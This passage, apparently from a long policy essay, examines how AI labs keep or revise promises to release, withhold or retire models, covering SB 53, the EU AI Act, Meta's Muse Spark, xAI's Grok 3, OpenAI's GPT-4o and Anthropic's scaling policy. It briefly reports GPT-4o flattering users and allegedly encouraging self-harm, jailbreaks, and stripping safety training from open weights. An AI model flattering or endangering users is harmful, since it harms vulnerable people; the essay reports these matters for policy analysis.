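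Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and courts can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers reduced the proposed maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A fine of this size would hardly change a decision about a valuable model, though a public finding that a lab had broken its own rules might drive away customers.

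Outsiders may never learn that a lab skipped a step in its framework, so holding the lab to it depends heavily on staff. The California Legislature required large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. Another law firm, Steptoe, points out that employees can also sue if a company retaliates against them. Outside developers who were counting on a release have no such right to sue.

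SB 53 requires a lab to follow its framework, but the lab writes the framework and can rewrite it, even to make it weaker. The lab must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Less than two months after the Act took effect, Anthropic replaced its main safety policy and dropped its commitment to pause. The company explained its reasons publicly, and a disclosure law can't require much more than that.

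Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. This makes it harder to tell which promises the attorney general could enforce. If a commitment appears only in a company's voluntary policy, breaking it may not violate the duty to follow the legal framework, although a false statement about it could still get the company into trouble. One sensible reason to keep two documents is that a lab may be willing to try out ambitious goals in public only if it won't be fined for missing one. But readers then have to check which document contains a firm promise.

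Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company that kept ignoring its framework could pay more than in California.

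The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, assess each of their most capable models against it and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. When they change the framework, they must record how and why. They have to publish much less, sometimes only a summary.

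The code also contains a test that can override a promise to release. Before developing a model further or putting it on the market, a signatory must decide whether the model's systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them before going ahead. Suppose a lab had promised to publish a model's weights in June and found in May that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Under the code, the lab would have to miss the date, and it could show disappointed developers that it hadn't done so just for its own convenience.

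This protection depends on the lab's judgment, because each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A lab eager to keep a release date could set them loosely, although it would have to defend them to the AI Office. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. The AI Act still requires companies that don't sign to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they can propose another way of doing so. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end hosted access, but if the weights are open, it would remove only the copies the company controls.

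SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules give some legal force to promises to hold back models and almost none to promises to release them. That makes sense if the main concern is catastrophic harm, but someone who depends on future open weights gets little help from these laws and has to rely on a contract or the lab's reputation.

### How companies have kept promises that nobody enforces

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 show how companies behave when breaking a commitment carries no penalty. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed in 2023 or 2024 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, or whether it limited which staff could access the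 model weights. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed a year later than most. The average score for securing unreleased model weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met two of its three requirements.

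These scores measure public evidence, so a company that discloses nothing is scored as failing. The companies had not agreed to publish proof of most of what they did, and some may have kept their word without saying so. They have the best excuse for silence on weight security, because describing their defences in detail could help a thief. The weight security commitment also makes little sense for signatories that mostly use other companies' models. The 17% is therefore only weak evidence that companies left their weights unprotected, though it is good evidence that outsiders could not check.

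Companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This low score is harder to excuse, because a company that offers such rewards wants people to know about them. If the researchers found no offer, there probably wasn't one. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them did not make models that produce either, and most of these companies passed automatically.

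Vague wording caused much of the uncertainty. The commitments did not define "protecting children", so a company could meet that commitment in many ways. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for it because Meta worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.

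The scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. The 30 questions also don't cover whether a company kept a promise to release or withhold a model. Most concern research, testing and reporting, which usually cost a company less than giving up a product.

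## Promises to release and keep available: OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, Meta and xAI have promised to publish their work or keep a model available, which can mean giving up a product. Most of these promises were short, and several were remarks or social media posts by a chief executive. Their wording determines whether a company that later changed course broke its promise or used an exception it had already stated.

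### OpenAI's early openness

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit that would share its work. Its founding announcement said that researchers "will be strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". Only the line about patents is a firm promise, since researchers can be encouraged to publish and still decide not to. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, from the same month, was looser. It said the company would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" but did not define when that would be.

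At least one founder already expected OpenAI to share less over time. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued it. A researcher who joined in 2016 because of the public announcement could not have learned of this plan from it. Bostrom's worry about openness as a recruiting tool applies here.

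In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said that it published most of its research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The warning worked as an escape clause, and a very broad one because OpenAI named no capability or test that would trigger it. OpenAI did give safety and security as reasons for publishing less, and did not include commercial rivalry.

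When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, although he expected that to change. He also said of the company's early openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that AI would eventually become so powerful that publishing it would be unwise. By his account, then, the exception in the Charter covered only safety, the less important of the two reasons.

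OpenAI's leaders have since disagreed about open source. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on the issue. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. That August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after safety tests.

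OpenAI suffered little visible harm from becoming less open. Critics mocked its name, and it had to fight Musk's lawsuit. But it kept attracting staff and investors, and ChatGPT brought it hundreds of millions of users, few of whom chose the company for its publications.

### Meta's case for open weights

Meta went further than OpenAI. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1, which it described as the first open model to reach the frontier. In an essay the same day, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "Meta is committed to open source AI" and that, starting the following year, he expected "future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry" (quoted by Dataconomy). A developer could reasonably conclude that Meta's best models would stay open, but Zuckerberg had not promised to publish any particular one.

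He defended openness partly on safety grounds. According to TIME, he argued that outside scrutiny makes open systems better at avoiding accidental harm. He thought governments and large companies could police deliberate misuse because they would have similar models and more computing power. He also said that closing American models would not keep them from China, since most technology companies could not stop China from stealing them.

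Critics disputed each step of the argument. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, pointed out that some of the large actors with the most computing power are authoritarian states. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI argued that attackers need to succeed only once, and that a virus can spread in days while a treatment may take years to deploy. He also objected that giving away advanced models makes little sense as a response to the risk that hostile states could steal them.

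Zuckerberg allowed for an exception in a podcast that year, saying that if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt it was not responsible to open source the model, "then we won't". This exception is sensible, but it depends entirely on Meta's judgment. He gave it in an interview, as the Swiss National Bank's vice-chairman did with his conditions for dropping the franc floor, so developers who read only the essay would have missed it.

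In July 2025, Zuckerberg put the exception in writing. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reported that he now expected superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, to raise new safety concerns. His statement was a warning about future models, much like OpenAI's in 2018, and didn't refer to a failed test or a dangerous model.

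Meta's commercial position had also changed. In 2024, Zuckerberg had said that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models. Under the earlier penalty formula, Meta's gain from closing a model was small, so even a weak promise was believable. Then Llama 4 disappointed its users in April 2025. Two months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta went on to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure, which gave it more reason to keep its models from competitors.

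### The closed Muse Spark

On April 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model in a year, without releasing the weights. Most people could use it only through Meta's own assistant, and a few selected partners got a private preview of the API. Kahn points out that this made Muse Spark more closed than the models Meta's rivals sold. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the same day, gave no safety reason for keeping the weights closed. Meta wrote that tests of the model showed strong safeguards in every risk category it had measured, and that it applied the same standards to open models, closed models and those offered through an API.

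In May, Wang gave a safety reason, telling Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", especially in biology, according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy didn't work*. Meta had therefore judged it unsuitable for open release, and Wang said other labs were running into the same problem.

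His explanation does not contradict what Meta wrote in April. Meta's safeguards for the hosted model included product filters and automatic monitoring of live traffic, neither of which would work on a downloaded copy. A model could therefore be safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish, even by the same standard. Meta also acknowledged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that the model was vulnerable to attackers who adapted their jailbreaks as they went. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

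Wang's account still warrants caution because he gave it a month after the launch, when developers were already complaining, and he was describing early training, not the finished model. A company that wanted to close its best model for profit could have said the same thing. But Meta had publicly kept an exception for dangerous capabilities since 2024, and biology is one of the areas where that exception makes the most sense. If the test results were as Wang described, Meta was right to use the exception.

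The most visible harm was to developers. *Life After Llama*, a newsletter article, described the launch as a pivot away from Meta's open-weights strategy. Osmani, a software engineer, wrote that many people experienced it as a loss because Llama had been the face of open AI for the past couple of years. He found Meta's caution understandable but hoped the company would reconsider. Nobody seems to have measured how many developers moved to other models. The complaints show that Meta lost goodwill, but not how much business or influence it lost.

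### The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2

Meta launched an updated version, Muse Spark 1.2, on August 5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). It was better at coding, and its weights were also closed. Five days later, Meta promised to open them (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*).

In the essay that Meta published on August 10, Zuckerberg wrote only that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". The company was more specific elsewhere, saying it would open the weights for "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios. Arkolith's *Meta's Muse Glimmer Puts Local AI Agents Back in Play* reported that Zuckerberg and Wang both repeated this publicly. Also on August 10, Meta published the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer.

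Meta's promise had no explicit safety exception. But the words "a version of" allowed Meta to change the model before publishing it, and "coming weeks" set no date. Meta also announced in the essay that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, so a bad review would have given the company a respectable reason to stop a release.

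The directors' power is less clear. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the only person deciding how to deploy superintelligence. But he did not write that the board could block a release, and he controls most of the votes that elect the directors. In Lohmann's terms, the directors are independent mostly because overruling them would probably cause him some embarrassment. The board's review would be more convincing if Meta published the findings.

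Meta had several reasons besides principle to make the promise. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that it wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Openness also set it apart from those rivals and helped it ask Washington for looser rules on training data. Patience sees the new strategy mainly as a way for Meta to distribute its AI on hardware it does not control. All these motives could make the company eager to release a model, though the money it had spent could also give it a reason to close one.

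The promise did not reassure safety campaigners. Fortune (2026) reported that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable.

Meta's promise was more defensible than a similar promise about a future model would have been, because Muse Spark 1.2 already existed and Meta had tested it for hosted use. Meta still had to learn whether the model would be safe without its hosted safeguards, but it did not have to guess what the model could do. In the earlier worked example, this would mean knowing much more about p, the chance of danger, before promising.

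On September 2, Meta released the more capable Muse Spark 1.3 without having decided whether to open it, but still planned to open 1.2, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). In mid-October it launched Muse Wonder, an even stronger model, and kept it closed. On October 15 it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open, just over nine weeks after saying it would do so in the "coming weeks".

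Developers got roughly what Meta had promised, but it was less useful than it had seemed in August. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's best available model when the company made the promise, and by October it had released two better ones. Muse Spark Open also has its own licence, which is more restrictive than the Apache 2.0 licence used for Glimmer. Its commercial terms are limited, though many developers, but not all, can use the model for free.

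### What changed between May and October

Meta has said little about why a family of models that was unsuitable for open release in spring was suitable by autumn. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework. Meta put detailed results in a model card but released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it said would be available soon.

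Wang's statement in May was about the original Muse Spark, but the model Meta published was a later version with extra training. If that training solved the problem, Meta based its decision on the evidence, as a lab should when it has doubts about a promise.

But users of open weights can easily remove safety training of this kind, as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss showed. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the day the weights came out. These tools help honest developers but also make it easier to undo Meta's extra training. The most informative test would be whether a determined attacker could restore the dangerous biological abilities that Wang described. Meta did not mention such a test in its announcement.

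Groups with fairly modest resources can also run the model. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, and Meta advertised that two Apple desktop computers can run it. This weakens the expectation that misuse of frontier open weights will come mainly from well-resourced actors, although retraining the model would take far more computing power than running it.

The rules may have changed as well. In April Meta used its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it promised to review at least once a year. By October it was citing a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The new name does not show that Meta loosened its thresholds, and the company may have tightened them. Readers would have to compare the two documents to learn whether the model improved or the standard changed.

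Chinese rivals had also released new open models in July and August, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some distance, but still behind the best Chinese ones, including these two. If people could already download more capable models, Meta's release added less danger in October than it would have in April. This is a good argument for the release, but Meta did not use it in its announcement, so there is no public evidence that Meta released the model for this reason. The argument also works only if the Chinese models were at least as capable in biology, where Wang had said the problem was, and Lambert's general ranking does not establish that.

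The commercial change is easier to see. Once Muse Wonder was out, Meta no longer needed to protect Muse Spark 1.2 as its best product. The two releases were three days apart. Meta may have waited for its safety work to finish or for a stronger model to sell, and the dates fit either explanation.

It is unclear whether the promise pushed Meta into a release it would otherwise have refused, but it did make refusal more awkward. The chief executive and the chief AI officer had both told the public that the weights were coming, at a time when the company was trying to win developers back. Meta published the weights before the full evaluation report, which is consistent with haste. However, it took several weeks longer than most people would have expected from its announcement, and it put at least some of that time, or some money, into extra safety training. It could also have delayed further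 without plainly breaking its word.

The promise probably made it harder for Meta to decide against release, but no public evidence shows that it changed the decision. Better evidence would be when Meta finished testing the open version, whether anyone on its safety team advised waiting, and what the directors concluded. A promise with a fixed date in September would have been a harder test, because Meta would have had to choose between meeting the date and taking the extra weeks.

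Muse Wonder is an example of Meta's current policy. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Performance sounds like a commercial reason, and Wang did not say how much weight each reason carried. Kitson also links the release of Muse Spark Open to the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models. That seems a weak motive for a model of this size, because the exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, as Constantin explains.

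Some people saw hypocrisy in the decision. In September, Zuckerberg had said it was "quite dangerous" for labs to train advanced models and not release them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. But he had also said that not everything Meta does is open source. Meta lets the public use Muse Wonder through its own servers without publishing the weights. This is consistent with his argument about concentrated power, although his 2024 essay had led developers to hope for more.

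### xAI and Grok 3

In August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk called the company's best model of 2024. He wrote on X that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months". He gave no exceptions, including for safety. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, reported the promise as "within the next six months", which makes an estimate sound like a deadline. Musk's own wording meant a release around late February 2026, so a short delay would not have broken his promise.

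In early February, someone asked on X whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and Musk answered "Yes". TechBriefly wrote that this confirmation "fulfills" his pledge, but Musk had only repeated it. He gave no new date, although the old one was only a couple of weeks away. It isn't possible to tell from the February reports whether xAI published the weights afterwards, so the promise is best classed as repeated, with its outcome unconfirmed. Anyone can check by looking for the weights on Hugging Face, the site where xAI put Grok 2.5.

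xAI published Grok 1 in 2024 and tends to open an older model once its successor is working well. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, had been in public use for about six months when Musk promised to open it, and would be a year old when the weights were due. By then xAI would have seen how people misused it, and other labs would probably have published something similar. xAI therefore gave up little option value by making the promise. The promise was also less useful to developers, since most of them would rather have a new model than a year-old one.

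Musk had commercial reasons to make the promise. Jiang describes it as part of a race with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose free models had won over American businesses and universities. Musk was also suing OpenAI for abandoning openness, and would have looked inconsistent if his own company had published nothing. We can't tell from either reason whether he would keep the promise if a test of Grok 3 went badly. xAI may have missed its date, but it gave no public safety reason in February, when Musk was still answering "Yes".

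### GPT-4o and the promise of notice

A lab can also disappoint people by withdrawing a model they already use. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. It wanted a single system that would automatically adjust how much reasoning it used for each question. OpenAI had not promised to keep GPT-4o, but many people had arranged their work around it. Some had grown attached to its warm style and said losing it felt like losing a friend.

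Users complained so loudly about losing GPT-4o that OpenAI reversed itself almost at once. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued things about GPT-4o that GPT-5 lacked. Within a week OpenAI had restored the model for all paying users, but not for free users, and Altman promised, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

This promise is much easier to keep safely than a promise of permanent access. It let OpenAI withdraw the model for any reason as long as it warned people first, and it didn't define how much warning counted as "plenty". It made no exception for emergencies, though users would probably have forgiven OpenAI for withdrawing the model without warning in one. OpenAI could also change the model's behavior in the meantime, because it still held the weights.

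OpenAI already had reason to want that freedom. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that it would endorse users' bad ideas and encourage their anger, and it withdrew the update within days. Two weeks after Altman's promise, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. In November, plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits blamed the model for suicides and delusions.

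OpenAI responded by keeping GPT-4o available, but in September it began passing sensitive messages to a newer, more cautious model, even when a user had chosen GPT-4o. Some users reasonably objected that they were no longer getting the model they had paid for. However, Altman had promised notice of the model's removal, not that it would answer every message.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had used their feedback to improve its newer models. It did not give safety as a reason. The 0.1% figure is a weak measure of demand because OpenAI had limited the model to paying customers, a small minority of its users. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

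Fifteen days is not obviously "plenty of notice". It gives someone time to save their conversations and try another model, but a business that had built its procedures around GPT-4o might need months. OpenAI left the model available to developers through its API at that point, which protected many of these businesses. The lawsuits and the cost of running the model for so few people may have given the company other reasons to retire it, but this is inference. If OpenAI thought the model was harming vulnerable users, saying so would have made the short notice period easier to defend.

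The affair brought OpenAI a week of bad publicity in August and more protests in February. It also shows that users can force a company to restore hosted access when many of them complain at once. By February, six months later, most people had moved on, and those who remained were unable to get access restored.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What the company promised | Exception | What it did | Reason it gave | Visible cost |
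|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research, from 2015 | To encourage publication and share patents | "When applicable"; from 2018, safety and security | Published less, and withheld most details of GPT-4 | Competition and safety | Criticism and Musk's lawsuit |
| Meta's Llama policy, from 2024 | A general commitment to open source | A model too dangerous to open | Kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 | Biological and other risks, stated in May | Lost goodwill among developers |
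| Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 | Weights for "a version" within weeks | None stated, but board review | Published after nine weeks, with extra safety training | The model met its safety thresholds | None from reversal; criticism of the plan itself |
| xAI's Grok 3, August 2025 | Weights in about six months | None | Repeated the promise in February 2026; release unconfirmed | None for any delay | None clear |
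| OpenAI's GPT-4o, August 2025 | "Plenty of notice" before removal | None | Gave 15 days' notice and removed it from ChatGPT | Few people still used it | Protests from users |

The companies changed course four times in these cases, or three times not counting OpenAI's first withdrawal of GPT-4o. Only Meta gave danger as its main reason, when it explained why it had closed Muse Spark. OpenAI gave danger as one of two reasons for publishing less, and its chief scientist ranked danger second. OpenAI gave product reasons both times it withdrew GPT-4o, even though people had alleged that the model had caused serious harm.

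The one-in-four share comes from too few cases to support a general conclusion. Even if the four cases were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from below 1% to about 81%. They are not a random sample, because they are famous for a well-known company disappointing many people, and a lab that quietly publishes a model on time gets far less attention. The four reversals also come from only two companies, so one company's habits could account for half of them or more.

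The stated reasons may also mislead, because companies choose what to tell the public. A lab that closes a model may cite safety because it sounds better than profit, which would make danger look more common than it is. When a lab retires a model that has led to lawsuits, low demand sounds better than danger, and citing it would make danger look rarer. A better study would first list every release promise that labs made over several years, then check what became of them, as researchers did with the White House commitments. It would also compare the reasons companies gave with their test results from the time.

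## Promises to hold back: Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic put its main promise to hold back in a formal policy, which it has revised eight times since September 2023. It keeps a public log of the changes, so anyone can check what it had promised on a given date. People still disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word by dropping its commitment to pause in February 2026.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

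In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic linked its safeguards to what its models could do and grouped them into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, required stronger defences against misuse and theft of the weights than ASL-2 did. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The sentence appeared in bold on the second page, according to a 2023 comment by an Anthropic researcher reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

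This promise covered training as well as release, so Anthropic could not have kept it by restricting a dangerous model to internal use. Anthropic had promised to pause unless it met certain standards, some of which it had not yet written. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

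The promise also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace in their assessment for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help to stop it. The second version required only that a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also make a serious case to the US government for regulation if this happened.

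The first exception would almost never have applied. The second could have applied in ordinary competition, since it required only that a rival have a similar model and weaker safeguards. The second exception was in a footnote, which helps explain why many people remembered the promise but not the exception.

| Version | In force from | Main change affecting the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
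| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception, covering rivals with weaker safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for each level by the time models reach the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; two narrower promises to delay |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
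| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic took the early versions seriously, even in small matters. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work.

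The promise first became demanding in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model gave little help to someone making a biological weapon. It put ASL-3 safeguards in place, so it did not need to pause. That same month, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned, sensibly, that a trick that let thousands of users get past the safeguards was more likely to lead to a biological weapon than theft by one of a few skilled employees. But Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it, which made its reason harder for outsiders to trust.

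### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic argued that no single company controls the total risk from AI. If a careful developer paused while others kept going, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

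The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still promised to maintain ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had previously planned to hold itself to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights, but it made this a recommendation for the industry instead.

Anthropic also removed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have crossed it, and the company would then have had to argue that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. That requirement might soon have applied. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that it was becoming increasingly hard to be confident about that. However, Anthropic had already voluntarily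 published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which addressed some of the same issues.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more openness. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it calls public targets, not hard commitments. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, must both approve the Risk Report.

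Version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own until its safeguards are as good as theirs.

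The promise to match careful competitors resembles the conditional promise that would help both labs in the earlier example. But it requires evidence about every competitor, so a single careless or secretive lab cancels it. Between these two cases, Anthropic has much more freedom than before. Mowshowitz points out that the old exception depended on a rival's conduct, whereas Anthropic can now be the first to pass a threshold without the safeguards it recommends.

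Anthropic has since softened the impression that it would never pause. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to do so, and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the two promises do not cover, though outsiders could hardly ever show that it had not. The stronger changes concern oversight. The trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic now only has to show the unredacted report to 200 employees, where it once promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance. It says some details are too sensitive to share so widely, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important. Version 3.4 was still current on December 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

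### Karnofsky's case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He says he never expected them to produce a voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies to work on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky thinks the first of these partly worked. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic had to make it hard to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had to build classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and engineers had to run them cheaply on every relevant product. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests and decide which customers could have exemptions. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky believes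 Anthropic would not have got as far without a public goal that everyone knew its leaders supported. He is less sure about security. The policy led to serious work on preventing theft of the model weights, but he worries that it drew attention away from many duller improvements.

Anthropic's staff generally understood the later levels to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so much that it amounted to a pause. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Karnofsky says that because the goal seemed out of reach, it did not inspire the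 urgency that ASL-3 had. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline came late.

He also says the promise distorted how Anthropic assessed its own models. Everyone knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that a model fell short of it. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

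Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause would do a lab 100 units of harm, and that wrongly denying a model had crossed a threshold would do it 150 once the truth came out. The lab is then better off declaring a crossing only if it thinks the chance that the model has crossed is above two in three. If declaring a crossing led only to an extra report and an outside review, which together did 10 units of harm, the lab would be better off declaring one once that chance passed about 7%. So a milder consequence can produce a much earlier warning, though the warning then does less to stop the model.

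A lab that regrets promising to hold a model back has a reason to understate the danger. This is the reverse of the problem with promises to release, which give a lab that regrets them a reason to exaggerate it. An independent tester would help in both cases.

Karnofsky's last argument is that a company that paused on its own would achieve little. He describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for biological risks, and after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if Anthropic had paused on inconclusive evidence, it would have looked alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and hire staff. He accepts that a pause could sometimes be right, but does not trust anyone to say in advance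 when it would be.

The grey-zone argument is strong, and it applies to any promise that depends on a capability threshold. The claim that a pause would achieve little is harder to assess. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 after early signs that Astra might be dangerous, and few people dismissed the pause as a false alarm. But it lasted two weeks, not years, and followed a visible incident.

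### What the critics say

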